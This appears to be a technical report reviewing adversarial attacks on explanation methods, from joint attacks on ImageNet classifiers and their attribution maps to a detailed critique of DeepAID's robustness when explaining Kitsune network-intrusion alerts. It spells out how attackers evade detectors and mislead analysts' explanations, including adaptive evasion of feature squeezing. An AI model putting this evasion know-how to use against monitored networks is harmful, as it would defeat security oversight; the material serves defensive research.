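An ordinary adversarial image fools the classifier, but its attribution map often looks odd, and someone who checks the map may notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, therefore designed an attack that controls both. The attacker picks a target label $c_t$ and a target map $m_t$, such as the map of the unaltered image, and solves

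$$\min_x\;\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x),c_t\big)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}\big(g(x;f),m_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The first loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier $f$ assigns to the target label. The second is the squared distance between the map from the explainer $g$ and the target map. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. The attacker knows the weights of both the classifier and the explainer.

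Zhang and colleagues tested four explainers on two large ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each. They chose the target labels at random.

| Explainer | How it produces a map | Addition to the basic attack | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | Absolute gradient of the class probability | Smooth replacement for the derivative of ReLU | 100% | 100% |
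| CAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's outputs | None | 100% | 100% |
| MASK | Search for a small region that the prediction depends on | Alternating updates of image and map | 98% | 96% |
| RTS | Second network that predicts the map directly | Extra loss on that network's encoder | 100% | 100% |

A trial counts as a success if the classifier outputs the target label, whatever the map looks like. These success rates are about as high as those of an ordinary attack, so adding a loss term for the explanation barely reduces the attacker's ability to fool the classifier.

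Zhang and colleagues compared maps by applying a threshold to each one and calculating the Jaccard similarity of the highlighted areas. On ResNet-50, the average similarity to the original map after their attack was 0.93 for RTS and 0.65 for MASK, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 after an ordinary attack. The average exceeded 0.5 for all four explainers, a threshold they use for plausible maps by analogy with object detection. The improvement over an ordinary attack was relatively small for GRAD. They also attacked a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, and the average similarity was above 0.62 for every explainer.

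Zhang and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, which detects adversarial images by comparing the classifier's predictions before and after the image is simplified. With smoothing over 3 × 3 pixels, it caught 98.6% of the attacks on MASK and 99.0% of those on RTS. They then made the attack adaptive by adding a loss that penalizes differences between the two predictions, and the detection rates fell to 16.5% and 3.4%. The maps remained about as similar to the originals as they were without this loss.

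### Attacking an explainer that runs its own search

MASK is the closest of the four explainers to a reference search, because it has no formula for the map. It looks for a small part of the image whose replacement by noise sharply lowers the probability of the predicted class. For each image it solves

$$m_*(x)=\arg\min_m\,\ell_{\text{map}}(m;x)$$

where $\ell_{\text{map}}$ combines that probability with a penalty on the size of the replaced part. The attacker needs to know how $m_*(x)$ changes with $x$. An exact answer would mean running the whole search again after every change to the image.

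Zhang and colleagues instead maintain a running estimate $m$, which starts as the true map of the original image, and alternate between two updates. The first holds the image fixed and improves $m$ by gradient descent on $\ell_{\text{map}}$. The second changes the image, using the map that one further step of the search would produce:

$$m'(x)=m-\xi\,\nabla_m\ell_{\text{map}}(m;x)$$

The step size is $\xi$. Unlike $m$, which is just a stored array of numbers, $m'$ depends on the image through an explicit formula. By the chain rule, the gradient of the joint loss is

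$$\nabla_x\ell_{\text{prd}}\;-\;\lambda\,\xi\,\big[\nabla^2_{xm}\ell_{\text{map}}(m;x)\big]\,\nabla_m\ell_{\text{int}}(m',m_t)$$

The matrix of mixed second derivatives describes how changing each pixel would change the direction of the next search step. If the attacker used $m$ itself, the second term would be zero, and the attacker could not use the loss on the explanation to decide how to change the image.

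In their implementation, Zhang and colleagues took several gradient steps instead of one, both to update the map and to look ahead, because this converged faster. They summed the explanation loss over the resulting maps to stabilize the process. The running estimate can still drift from the map that MASK would produce, so they replaced it at intervals, for example every 50 iterations, with a map that MASK computed for the current image. Their lookahead therefore starts from a map that is usually close to the solution, which makes it a much less crude approximation than replacing a whole search with its first step from the input.

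They also split the image update into two steps. The first reduced the prediction loss, and the second was the largest step on the explanation loss that kept the classifier's confidence above a set level. An attacker could use the same rule against an anomaly detector by replacing the confidence with the anomaly score, so that no step stops the detector from flagging the input.

### Security data without access to the weights

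Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, attacked gradient-based explanations on tabular security data rather than photographs. Their attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker does not need to know the model's weights. They tested it on three datasets, each with its own model, and report that it misled the classifier and the explanation together, and also the explanation alone.

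The second goal matches the attack on an alarm's explanation, but there is no sign that any of the three models was an anomaly detector. Kuppa and Le-Khac call the target a classifier and define the second goal as leaving its output unchanged. Their results are therefore evidence that such attacks can work on security data, but not that they work on unsupervised detectors.

A black-box attacker typically has to try many inputs and observe the outputs. An intruder on a monitored network rarely sees an anomaly score, let alone its explanation, and each failed attempt may raise another alarm. The intruder would probably practise on a stolen or imitated detector instead, and could then calculate gradients directly.

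### How much noise can do

If random noise alone removes 70% of the top pixels, a low overlap after an attack is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Kamath and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, arguing that random perturbations can look as effective as purpose-built attacks because the usual overlap measure counts a one-pixel shift as a complete miss. They propose a more lenient measure, which counts a pixel in the new top-k set as a match if it lies within a few pixels of one in the old set. The table gives their results for random noise on ImageNet, using a normally trained ResNet-50.

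| Explainer | Exact overlap | Overlap within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |

Purpose-built attacks also look weaker under the lenient measure. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the top-k attack left an exact overlap of about 40%. The overlap rose to more than 90% when Kamath and colleagues allowed a shift of one pixel, because much of the apparent damage was attribution moving to an adjacent pixel.

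However, the lenient measure can overstate how similar two maps are. With a tolerance of three pixels, each pixel has a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. By this report's own rough estimate, the neighbourhoods of 1,000 pixels scattered at random over a 50,000-pixel photograph would cover about 60% of it. Two unrelated maps would then have an overlap of around 0.6, compared with 0.02 under the exact measure. Real maps are more clustered, so their neighbourhoods cover less area, but the values of 0.71 to 0.79 are still weaker evidence of similarity than they appear.

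Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, and about 70% of the responses favoured the lenient measure. This is weak support, because they counted a response as favouring exact overlap only if the participant preferred the original map to the perturbed one. They counted every other response, including a preference for the perturbed map, as favouring the lenient measure.

The damage from random noise varies between experiments. On MNIST, random noise with the same budget as the attack left about 75% of the top 100 pixels in place, compared with 40% for the attack. Noise also did much less damage than the attack when Ghorbani and colleagues tested a different type of explanation, which lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction, on a classifier that distinguished roses from sunflowers. At ε = 8, a one-step attack left an average of only two of the five most influential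 images in the top five, and the rankings of all training images before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Slightly larger random noise left a rank correlation of 0.8.

An attack can move attributions much further than noise does and still produce a similar overlap figure. When noise alone reduces the overlap to 30%, an attack can lower it by at most another 30 percentage points. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the overlap after noise of the same size and the overlap expected by chance, which is about 4% for two random lists of five out of Kitsune's 115 features. Experiments are needed to measure how much noise changes a list of the top five features. The results for 1,000 pixels are a poor guide, because many pixels near the cut-off may have almost equal attributions.

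Many traffic statistics are near-duplicates, although they have no neighbours in the way pixels do. If an attack replaces a packet count over 10 seconds with the same count over a minute in a list of five, the Jaccard similarity of the two lists drops to 0.67, although an analyst would probably draw the same conclusion from either. Replacing one sender's packet count with another's lowers the similarity by the same amount but could send the analyst to the wrong machine.

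In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) also object to these tests because a low overlap may reveal a weakness of the network rather than of the explainer. Ghorbani and colleagues had already accepted this about their own results. A saliency map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at a given input, so if two nearby inputs have very different maps, the network itself behaves differently at those inputs. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare explanations only between nearby inputs with similar scores for the predicted class, and average the difference over those inputs.

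This is a reasonable way to choose between explainers, but it does not test security. An attacker looks for the worst case rather than the average, and the analyst is misled whether the fault lies with the explainer or the detector. Requiring similar scores would also exclude attacks that matter, since an anomaly score can fall by half and still be above the threshold.

### What carries over to anomaly detectors

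The step-by-step procedure applies to anomaly detectors almost unchanged, with the condition $S(x+\delta)\ge t$ replacing the label check. An original calculation for the four temperature sensors, whose explanation lists sensors 1 and 4, shows how it would work. The top-k attack lowers sensors 1 and 3 and raises sensors 2 and 4, all by the same amount. Sensor 3 replaces sensor 4 just above 0.025, the smallest ℓ∞ budget that can change the list. Above 0.075, sensor 2 also replaces sensor 1. The anomaly score starts at 0.315 and never falls below 0.305, so the detector still raises an alarm unless the threshold is within about 3% of the original score.

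The targeted attack also has a direct equivalent for traffic statistics, with a set of features instead of an image region. For example, the attacker might choose features that suggest a software bug. The mass-centre attack has no direct equivalent because traffic statistics have no positions.

The joint attack on label and explanation makes less sense for an intruder, because an intruder who evades detection triggers no alert to explain. However, an attacker could push harmless traffic over the detection threshold and give it the explanation of a serious intrusion, to keep analysts busy.

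One theoretical result from classifiers is misleading when applied to detectors. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a linear score $w^\top x$ has the same gradient everywhere, so no perturbation can change its saliency map. They name $g(w^\top x)$, a linear score followed by a nonlinear function, as the simplest vulnerable model, and calculate the relative change in a feature's attribution as

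$$\frac{w^\top\delta\;g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

This expression is the same for every feature, so it cancels when they divide the attributions by their total in their experiments. The ranking then depends only on $w$, so the simplest model they call vulnerable is immune to any attack on its top-K set. A linear autoencoder is not immune because its score is a squared distance, as the sensor example shows.

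The effect of the number of features is less clear. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that explanations of high-dimensional inputs are more fragile, and they found that explanations were harder to alter for the small images of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet photographs. Explanations of a detector with 115 features might then be more robust than those of an image classifier with some 150,000 pixel values. But the two image tests used different networks and different list lengths. Two lists of the top 100 of CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixels would overlap by about 10% by chance, compared with 2% for the top 1,000 in ImageNet, which may account for some of the difference in overlap.

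For photographs, a budget of 8 out of 255 is meant to keep the change invisible to a person. An analyst who sees a packet rate has no original to compare it with, so a much larger change might go unnoticed. A suitable budget for a detector would instead depend on how much an intruder can alter the traffic without spoiling the intrusion, which experiments on photographs don't measure.

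## An attack on a reference-search explainer of network anomalies

Han and colleagues attacked their own explainer, DeepAID, while it explained alerts from Kitsune, and the features it listed as responsible barely changed. However, they computed the attack on a much simpler explainer than the one they tested, so the result is hard to interpret without understanding both explainers.

### How DeepAID finds a normal reference

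DeepAID has separate explainers for tables, sequences and graphs. Kitsune's packet statistics need the tabular one. Han and colleagues scale each statistic to run from 0 to 1. For an anomaly $x$, they look for the reference $x^*$ that solves

$$\min_{x^*}\;\|x^*-x\|_2+\lambda\|x^*-x\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(x^*)<t,\quad x^*\in[0,1]^n$$

The ℓ2 term keeps the reference close to the anomaly. The ℓ0 term keeps the explanation short, since every feature in which the reference and the anomaly differ adds $\lambda$ to the total. The detector must score the reference as normal, and every feature must stay within its range. The explanation is the difference $x-x^*$.

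Gradient methods cannot solve this problem directly. The ℓ0 term counts features, so it provides no useful gradient, and minimising it exactly is NP-hard. The score is also a complicated function of the reference, and most optimisers cannot handle hard limits on every feature. Han and colleagues address each difficulty separately.

They turn the condition on the score into a penalty, $\mathrm{ReLU}(S(x^*)-(t-m))$, where $m$ is a small margin, 0.01 by default. The penalty shrinks as the score falls and reaches zero once the score is $m$ below the threshold $t$. Without this cutoff, the search would keep making the reference more typical of normal traffic, and the explanation would include differences unrelated to the alarm.

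To keep the features in range, Han and colleagues write the reference as $x^*=\tfrac12(\tanh u+1)$ and search over $u$. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so any $u$ gives a valid reference. However, the same step in $u$ moves a feature less when its value is near 0 or 1, and a feature at exactly 0 or 1 cannot move. If the features are scaled using normal traffic alone, an anomalous packet rate may exceed 1, and then no $u$ reproduces it. Han and colleagues do not discuss these cases, which are probably common in traffic statistics.

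The function to minimise is now

$$\mathcal D(x^*;x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(S(x^*)-(t-m)\big)+\lambda\|x^*-x\|_2$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the distance instead of the number of changed features. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.001 and 115 features between 0 and 1, the distance term cannot exceed 0.011. The search therefore depends mostly on the penalty on the score.

A selection procedure replaces the ℓ0 term. Starting from the anomaly, DeepAID repeats three operations 20 times:

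1. Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, takes a step that reduces $\mathcal D$, with a learning rate of 0.5.
2. DeepAID computes gradient × input at the new reference and selects the feature with the largest product.
3. DeepAID resets every other feature to its value in the anomaly.

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step moves every entry of $u$ by about 0.5, whether the gradient there is large or tiny. The relative sizes of the gradient entries still matter when DeepAID selects a feature.

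To list K features, DeepAID adds up the products over all iterations and keeps the K features with the highest totals. If the description is read literally, though, the reset leaves only one feature different from the anomaly, so DeepAID must keep several features in each iteration to produce a list of five. Han and colleagues mention selecting several at once as a way to save time.

The four temperature sensors show what one iteration does. In this original calculation, the threshold is 0.06 and the margin 0.01.

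| Stage | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.315 |
| After the Adam step | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.069 |
| Gradient × input | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.12 | |
| After the reset | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.267 |

The Adam step changes the values of all four sensors, which brings the score close to the threshold. Sensor 1 has the largest product, so it keeps its new value. The other three return to their old values, which raises the score again.

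More iterations would not help if DeepAID kept only one feature. Changing sensor 1 alone can lower the score to 0.152 at best, and changing any other single sensor lowers it less. Changing two sensors is enough, but only if they are the two high ones (1 and 2) or the two low ones (3 and 4). The saliency map's top two sensors are 1 and 4, and changing only those two cannot bring the score below 0.10. A two-feature search that ends at a normal reference must therefore give a different explanation from the saliency map.

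The selection formula ranks features by their product, not by its absolute value, so it favours features that are too high. A feature whose value is zero gets a product of zero, however steep its gradient. But the published explanations also include features that are too low. In an alert about commands sent to an infected device, one listed feature is an average packet length of 90, against 1,000 in the reference. Either too few features had positive products to fill the list, or the code ranks them by absolute value.

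The same explanation shows that a reference need not resemble real traffic. In Han and colleagues' table, the reference connection has an average packet length of 60 with a standard deviation of 10 over one time window, and an average of 1,000 over a shorter window. Real traffic could hardly produce both, because the longer window contains the packets of the shorter one. Kitsune may rate the combination as normal, but an analyst should not read it as a description of how the connection should have looked.

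DeepAID usually finds the features that matter to the detector. With K = 10, replacing the listed features with their reference values made Kitsune classify 91.5% of the anomalies as normal. Han and colleagues got the same figure for every number of iterations they tried between 10 and 100.

### One gradient step in place of the search

An attacker who wanted the exact gradient of DeepAID's output would have to differentiate through 20 Adam steps and 20 selections, and a selection jumps from one feature to another instead of changing smoothly. Han and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the explainer takes one ordinary gradient step from the anomaly and stops:

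$$x^*\approx x-\alpha\nabla\mathcal D(x;x)\qquad\text{so that}\qquad x-x^*\approx\alpha\nabla\mathcal D(x;x)$$

The attacker then looks for a perturbed anomaly $\tilde x$ whose approximate explanation is as far as possible from the original one:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\big\|\alpha\nabla\mathcal D(\tilde x;\tilde x)-\alpha\nabla\mathcal D(x;x)\big\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde x-x\|_2<\varepsilon$$

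This formula comes from the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text compares the values of $\mathcal D$ rather than its gradients. At the starting point, those values measure only how far the score is above $t-m$, so maximising their difference would change the score but not necessarily the explanation.

The approximation simplifies further. In $\mathcal D(x;x)$ the reference and the anomaly are the same point, so the distance between them is zero for every $x$ and contributes nothing to the gradient. (If only the reference moves, the Euclidean norm has no gradient at zero, but zero is a valid substitute and is what common software returns.) A flagged input has a score of at least $t$, which is above $t-m$, so the ReLU passes the score through with a slope of 1. The threshold and the margin are constants and disappear. What remains is

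$$\alpha\nabla\mathcal D(x;x)=\alpha\nabla S(x)$$

The approximate explainer is thus the saliency map of the reconstruction error, multiplied by a constant that does not affect the ranking. It omits the tanh substitution, Adam's scaling, gradient × input, the reset and the other 19 iterations. Han and colleagues compute a perturbation that distorts the saliency map, run the real DeepAID on the perturbed anomaly and count how many features on its list change.

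An attack that distorts the saliency map need not distort the result of the reference search. The smallest successful attack on the four sensors replaces sensor 4 with sensor 3 in the saliency map's top-2 set. A two-feature search that reaches a normal reference must return {1, 2} or {3, 4} before and after that perturbation.

The attacker maximises the change in the gradient by following the gradient of that change, which requires second derivatives of the score. This is easier with Kitsune than with a ReLU network. According to Mirsky and colleagues, Kitsune's autoencoders use the sigmoid activation function, which is smooth, so the attacker does not have to replace it with softplus. In each iteration, Han and colleagues change only the top-K features of the input, then clip the result to keep the whole perturbation within the ℓ2 budget.

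At the unperturbed anomaly, the objective is zero and its gradient gives no direction for increasing it. The attack therefore needs a small initial perturbation, which the appendix does not describe.

An attack can also increase the objective without changing anything an analyst would see. With a linear autoencoder scored by the sum of squared errors, enlarging every residual by the same percentage moves the gradient as far as any perturbation of that length can, but leaves the ranking unchanged. The attack could therefore use its whole budget to make the anomaly more severe. Kitsune's score is the square root of the average squared error, which fixes the gradient's length in the linear case, so the attack probably wastes less of its budget there. An attack aimed at the top-K set would still be a more direct test.

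### Results on Mirai traffic

The test used a recording of 764,137 packets from a network of connected devices infected by Mirai, malware that turns cameras and similar devices into remotely controlled bots. Han and colleagues trained Kitsune on the first 50,000 normal packets and used 10,000 anomalies to evaluate the explainers. On this recording, Kitsune detected 85% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 1.3% of normal packets.

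With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 and no random start, the Jaccard similarity between the lists before and after the attack stayed above 0.91. The similarity fell linearly as the budget grew. A budget of 0.2 lets an attacker change one feature by 0.2 of its range, or all 115 features by about 0.019 of their ranges.

An analyst needs to know the length of the list, K, to interpret an average of 0.91. If every changed list lost exactly one feature, about 27% of the lists would have changed with K = 5, and about half with K = 10.

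DeepAID has an optional defence, the random start, which begins the search at the anomaly plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each feature. This weakens the attack because the attacker computed the perturbation for a search that starts at the anomaly itself. At a budget of 0.2, noise with $\sigma$ of 0.02 or more removed most of the attack's effect.

Over 115 features, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.02$ has a typical Euclidean length of about 0.21, slightly more than the attack's budget. The defence worked well only once the noise was about as long as the perturbation.

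Noise also changes explanations when there is no attack. With $\sigma=0.04$, the lists with and without the random start had a similarity above 0.95, a loss of less than 0.05. The attack at a budget of 0.2 caused a loss of less than 0.09. Han and colleagues call the effect of the noise very small, but it would apply to every alert, whereas few alerts come from an intruder manipulating the explainer. With five features per list, a similarity of 0.95 could mean that 15% of all alerts had one feature replaced.

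Han and colleagues recommend a small $\sigma$ for this reason. They tested two scales against a range of budgets, and the captions to their results give the smaller as 0.005. They report that this scale also reduced the attack's effect without a loss of stability. Noise of that scale has a length of only about 0.05. DeepAID leaves the random start off by default, so an operator who doesn't change the settings gets only the protection of the search itself.

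Han and colleagues illustrate the result with a single anomaly. They vary its two most important features and map the attacker's objective and the actual effect on DeepAID over the resulting grid of perturbations. They measure the effect by the distance between the old and new references and by the Jaccard similarity of the lists. The attacker's objective rises steadily in one direction. After three or five iterations, the perturbations that change the list occupy only a small area in the direction the attacker would follow, so an attacker could easily step over it. As the number of iterations rises, the effect becomes smoother, and at 20 iterations it vanishes.

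This is better evidence than a failed attack because a grid covers every direction in the plane and does not depend on the attacker's choice. For this anomaly, changing those two features within the plotted range does not move the reference after 20 iterations. But Kitsune has 115 features, and this anomaly cannot be typical of all 10,000. If the effect vanished for all of them at 20 iterations, the default, the average similarity at a budget of 0.2 would be 1. Some explanations do change, and illustrating one of those would have been at least as informative.

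### Why the lists changed so little

Han and colleagues give two reasons for the robustness. First, the way DeepAID selects and resets features leaves its output without an overall gradient, so an attacker cannot directly calculate how to change that output. Second, the explanation comes from the end of a search rather than from the gradient at the anomaly, so an attacker who disturbs only the starting point will struggle to control the rest of the search.

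The missing gradient makes the attack harder to compute, but the explanation can still be unstable because the selection can switch between two features with almost equal products. An attacker might find such a switch by trial and error. Whether the robustness would hold against a stronger attack of that kind is a separate question.

The argument about the search has some support. The effect in the two-feature illustration faded as the search got longer, and Han and colleagues report that robustness to this attack increases with the number of iterations. They advise using more than five. DeepAID explained the detector equally well with 10 iterations and with 100, so the extra iterations have little downside except a longer running time.

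However, the attacker disturbs more than the starting point, because DeepAID also resets the unselected features to their perturbed values in every iteration. If the list has five features, 110 of the 115 return to the attacker's values each time. Most features therefore stay close to the perturbed input throughout the search, which gives the attacker 20 chances to influence the selection. The linear case also showed that searching does not protect the ranking by itself.

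The reset also makes the random start's success puzzling. After the first iteration, the unselected features return to their values in the anomaly, so the noise remains only in the selected features, the products from the first iteration and Adam's averages of earlier gradients. Yet the random start removed most of the attack's effect. Either the first iteration strongly influences the final list, or the code that Han and colleagues tested resets fewer features than their printed algorithm does.

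### Gaps in the experiment

The most useful missing test is this attack on a plain saliency map. It should work well there because it maximises the change in exactly that explanation. If the similarity of the saliency map's list had fallen to 0.3 under the same perturbations while DeepAID's stayed at 0.91, the search would be the reason for DeepAID's robustness. If the saliency map had also stayed near 0.9, either the attack was weak or Kitsune's gradients hardly vary within the budget, and DeepAID added little. Han and colleagues report this attack only for DeepAID, although they compared DeepAID with other explainers under random noise and under attacks on its distance terms.

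The attack does not require the alarm to remain, so its objective can reward evasion. When the score falls below $t-m$, the ReLU becomes flat and the approximate explanation is zero. This counts as a change as large as the entire original gradient, although there is no longer an alert to explain. A budget of 0.2 can greatly change the score of a mild anomaly. In the sensor example, it could lower the score from 0.315 to 0.13, which would prevent an alarm at any threshold between those values. Han and colleagues do not report how many of the perturbed inputs Kitsune still flagged.

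It is also unclear whether Kitsune flagged all 10,000 anomalies before the attack. In another experiment on the same recording, it flagged 66,597 of 78,739. When an anomaly scores below $t-m$, the attack's objective is flat and gives it no direction to follow, so the list probably doesn't change. If the test included missed anomalies in the same proportion, and their lists never changed, an overall similarity of 0.91 would mean a similarity of about 0.89 for the anomalies Kitsune flagged.

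All the figures come from one detector and one recording, so they may not hold even for a copy of Kitsune trained on another network. Han and colleagues tested a different part of DeepAID on recordings of several other attacks, including floods of connection requests and traffic interception, but they do not report robustness figures for those attacks.

They left out DeepLog, a detector that reads a system log as a sequence of message types and flags unlikely ones. Its inputs are discrete, so a perturbation of 0.01 has no meaning. They argue that this discreteness makes such explanations naturally more robust. That is true of attacks that need small numerical steps, but an intruder could instead add or remove a log entry, which they did not test.

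Their third detector looks for suspicious logins in a graph of users and machines. It converts each login into a list of continuous numbers. DeepAID runs the tabular search on that list, then looks for the login that best matches the reference. The gradient attack could in principle apply to those numbers, but an intruder controls only which account logs in to which machine and cannot set the numbers directly.

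Han and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might succeed. An attacker could corrupt the detector during training, and DeepAID would then faithfully explain a corrupted model. They could also steer the search towards a chosen false reference, a targeted version of the attack the paper tested. Finally, an intruder could craft an anomaly that is equally far from normal in many features, so that no short list of features explains it. This attack needs no access to the explainer's gradients, and it would leave the analyst with a long list or an arbitrary selection from it.

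## What a single-step approximation can and cannot show

Even a crude attack can prove that an explainer is fragile, because the attacker can run the real explainer on the perturbed input and see its list of features change. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one may exist. Han and colleagues attacked DeepAID with perturbations computed for a one-step version of it, and the resulting lists had an average Jaccard similarity above 0.91 to the originals. The worst perturbations within the same norm bound must lower that average at least as far, but the experiment doesn't show how much further they could lower it.

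### Where the approximation departs from the search

The approximate explainer moves each feature in proportion to its gradient, whereas in Adam's first step the gradient determines only the direction in which each entry of the search variable $u$ moves. If a perturbation halves one entry of the gradient and doubles another, the attacker's objective changes a lot, but Adam's first step in $u$ stays the same. If the perturbation instead pushes an entry from just above zero to just below it, the objective hardly changes, but Adam moves that feature the opposite way.

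The tanh substitution adds another mismatch. Adam's step of about 0.5 in $u$ can lower a feature from 0.5 to 0.27, but it lowers a feature at 0.99 only to 0.97. A plain gradient step does not adjust for where a feature lies in its range.

DeepAID then selects features by gradient × input and resets the rest, so the values of the features matter as well as their gradients. An original calculation with two features shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that normal data always satisfy $0.8x_1+0.6x_2=0.5$, and that the autoencoder copies each input to the nearest point on this line. The score is the squared distance from the line:

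$$S(x)=(0.8x_1+0.6x_2-0.5)^2$$

The gradient is always at right angles to the line, so feature 1 always ranks first in the saliency map. The threshold is 0.06, the margin is 0.01 and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.05. The last two columns describe the first iteration of the real search.

| Input | Score | Saliency map | Gradient × input after the Adam step | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
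| Original, (0.75, 0.85) | 0.372 | (0.976, 0.732) | 0.273, 0.264 | 1 |
| Moved away from the line, (0.79, 0.88) | 0.436 | (1.056, 0.792) | 0.374, 0.352 | 1 |
| Moved towards the line, (0.71, 0.82) | 0.314 | (0.896, 0.672) | 0.193, 0.192 | 1 |
| Moved parallel to the line, (0.72, 0.89) | 0.372 | (0.976, 0.732) | 0.263, 0.304 | 2 |

The single-step attack searches for the largest change in the gradient, so it moves the input straight towards or away from the line. Both moves change the gradient by 0.10, the most that the budget allows, but DeepAID still keeps feature 1. Moving the input parallel to the line changes neither the score nor the gradient, so the attacker's objective stays at zero even though DeepAID switches to feature 2.

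Han and colleagues' attack changes only the top-ranked features in each iteration. If it changed only feature 1 here, lowering it by 0.05 would also change DeepAID's selection. Raising it by 0.05 would not, but it gives the objective the same value, so the attacker cannot tell from the objective which change works. Later iterations could reinforce or undo the change in selection.

Stopping after one step also exaggerates some directions. Suppose that the search follows plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on a loss with curvature $h$ in some direction. After $k$ steps, the difference between anomaly and reference responds to a perturbation in that direction by the factor

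$$1-(1-\eta h)^k$$

With $\eta=0.5$ and two directions of curvature 1 and 0.1, the factors are 0.5 and 0.05 after one step, 0.97 and 0.23 after five, and 1.00 and 0.64 after 20. The one-step approximation makes the steep direction count ten times as much as the shallow one, but after 20 steps it counts only about 1.6 times as much. This bias does not show up with a linear detector, because the score has the same curvature in every direction that the autoencoder fails to copy.

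### Missing gradients can hide a weakness

Han and colleagues consider it an advantage that an attacker cannot calculate DeepAID's overall gradient. Researchers who test defences of image classifiers have learned to treat a missing gradient as a warning. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design left the attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits set in the original papers.

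"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of obfuscated gradients, and DeepAID's design could produce each of them. Selecting and resetting features makes the output jump, the optional random start makes the gradient random, and the 20-iteration loop can make the gradient vanish or explode. A gradient attack on DeepAID could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, although this doesn't prove that DeepAID is fragile.

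The closest precedent among the nine is PixelDefend, which also runs a search. Before classifying an image, it looks for a similar image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy under attack and dismissed attacking the whole search because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues ran the real search in the forward pass and used a simple approximation only to calculate the gradient in the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

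"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports that using an approximation of the defense in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend. Han and colleagues' attack also uses an approximation in both passes, since the one-step explainer supplies the value of the attacker's objective and its gradient.

Han and colleagues designed their attack for DeepAID and call it adaptive, but a defence can withstand one adaptive attack and still fail against another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 published defences they examined, although almost all had already faced adaptive attacks. They found that researchers often reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. Han and colleagues adapted their attack from attacks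 on gradient-based explainers, and it still targets a gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues also warn against objectives that are poor proxies for success, because an attack may optimize such an objective perfectly and still fail. The objective in the two-feature example has this fault.

k-Winners-Take-All, one of the 13 defences, resembles DeepAID's selection step. It keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of a classifier and sets the rest to zero. This makes the network's output jump when the image changes slightly, so the gradient at a point describes only its immediate surroundings. The developers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version also trained on adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

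DeepAID's test is in effect a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and tries it on another. Tramèr and colleagues observe that transfer attacks need the two models to be very similar and that even the best attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. DeepAID doesn't show this sign, since the similarity of its lists fell steadily as the budget grew. Another is that random search finds successful perturbations where gradient attacks find none, and Han and colleagues do not report a random search for the worst case. Even if DeepAID showed none of the five signs, its gradients could still be obfuscated. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense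 of Security* that the signs miss some cases, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

### The case for the search

Han and colleagues also argue that disturbing the start of a search gives little control over its end. This is their stronger argument because it concerns the explainer rather than the attacker's tools. If searches from nearby starting points converge, no attack on the starting point can change the list much, whether or not it uses gradients.

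The paper's own figures offer some evidence that the starting point matters little, at least under random noise. The random start disturbs the starting point but not the anomaly itself. With a noise scale of 0.04, the starting point typically moves more than twice as far as the attack's budget of 0.2 allows, yet the similarity of the lists stayed above 0.95.

An attacker perturbs not only the starting point of the search but also the anomaly's values, which the reset restores in every iteration. A useful experiment would perturb the starting point alone, then apply the same perturbation to the anomaly as well. If the list changed only when both were perturbed, the length of the search would offer little protection.

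Defense-GAN is also a precedent for a search that is hard to steer. It replaces an image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found perturbed images that would defeat a perfect version of this search. The real search uses gradient descent, which does not always find the closest image, so those images did not reliably defeat it. Their best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

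### Stronger attacks and their costs

An attacker could write out several iterations of the search as one long formula and differentiate through all of them, which is called unrolling. Unrolling all 20 iterations removes the bias from stopping early. Unrolling only five reduces the bias, but in the example with two curvatures, the steep direction would still appear 4.3 times as important as the shallow one.

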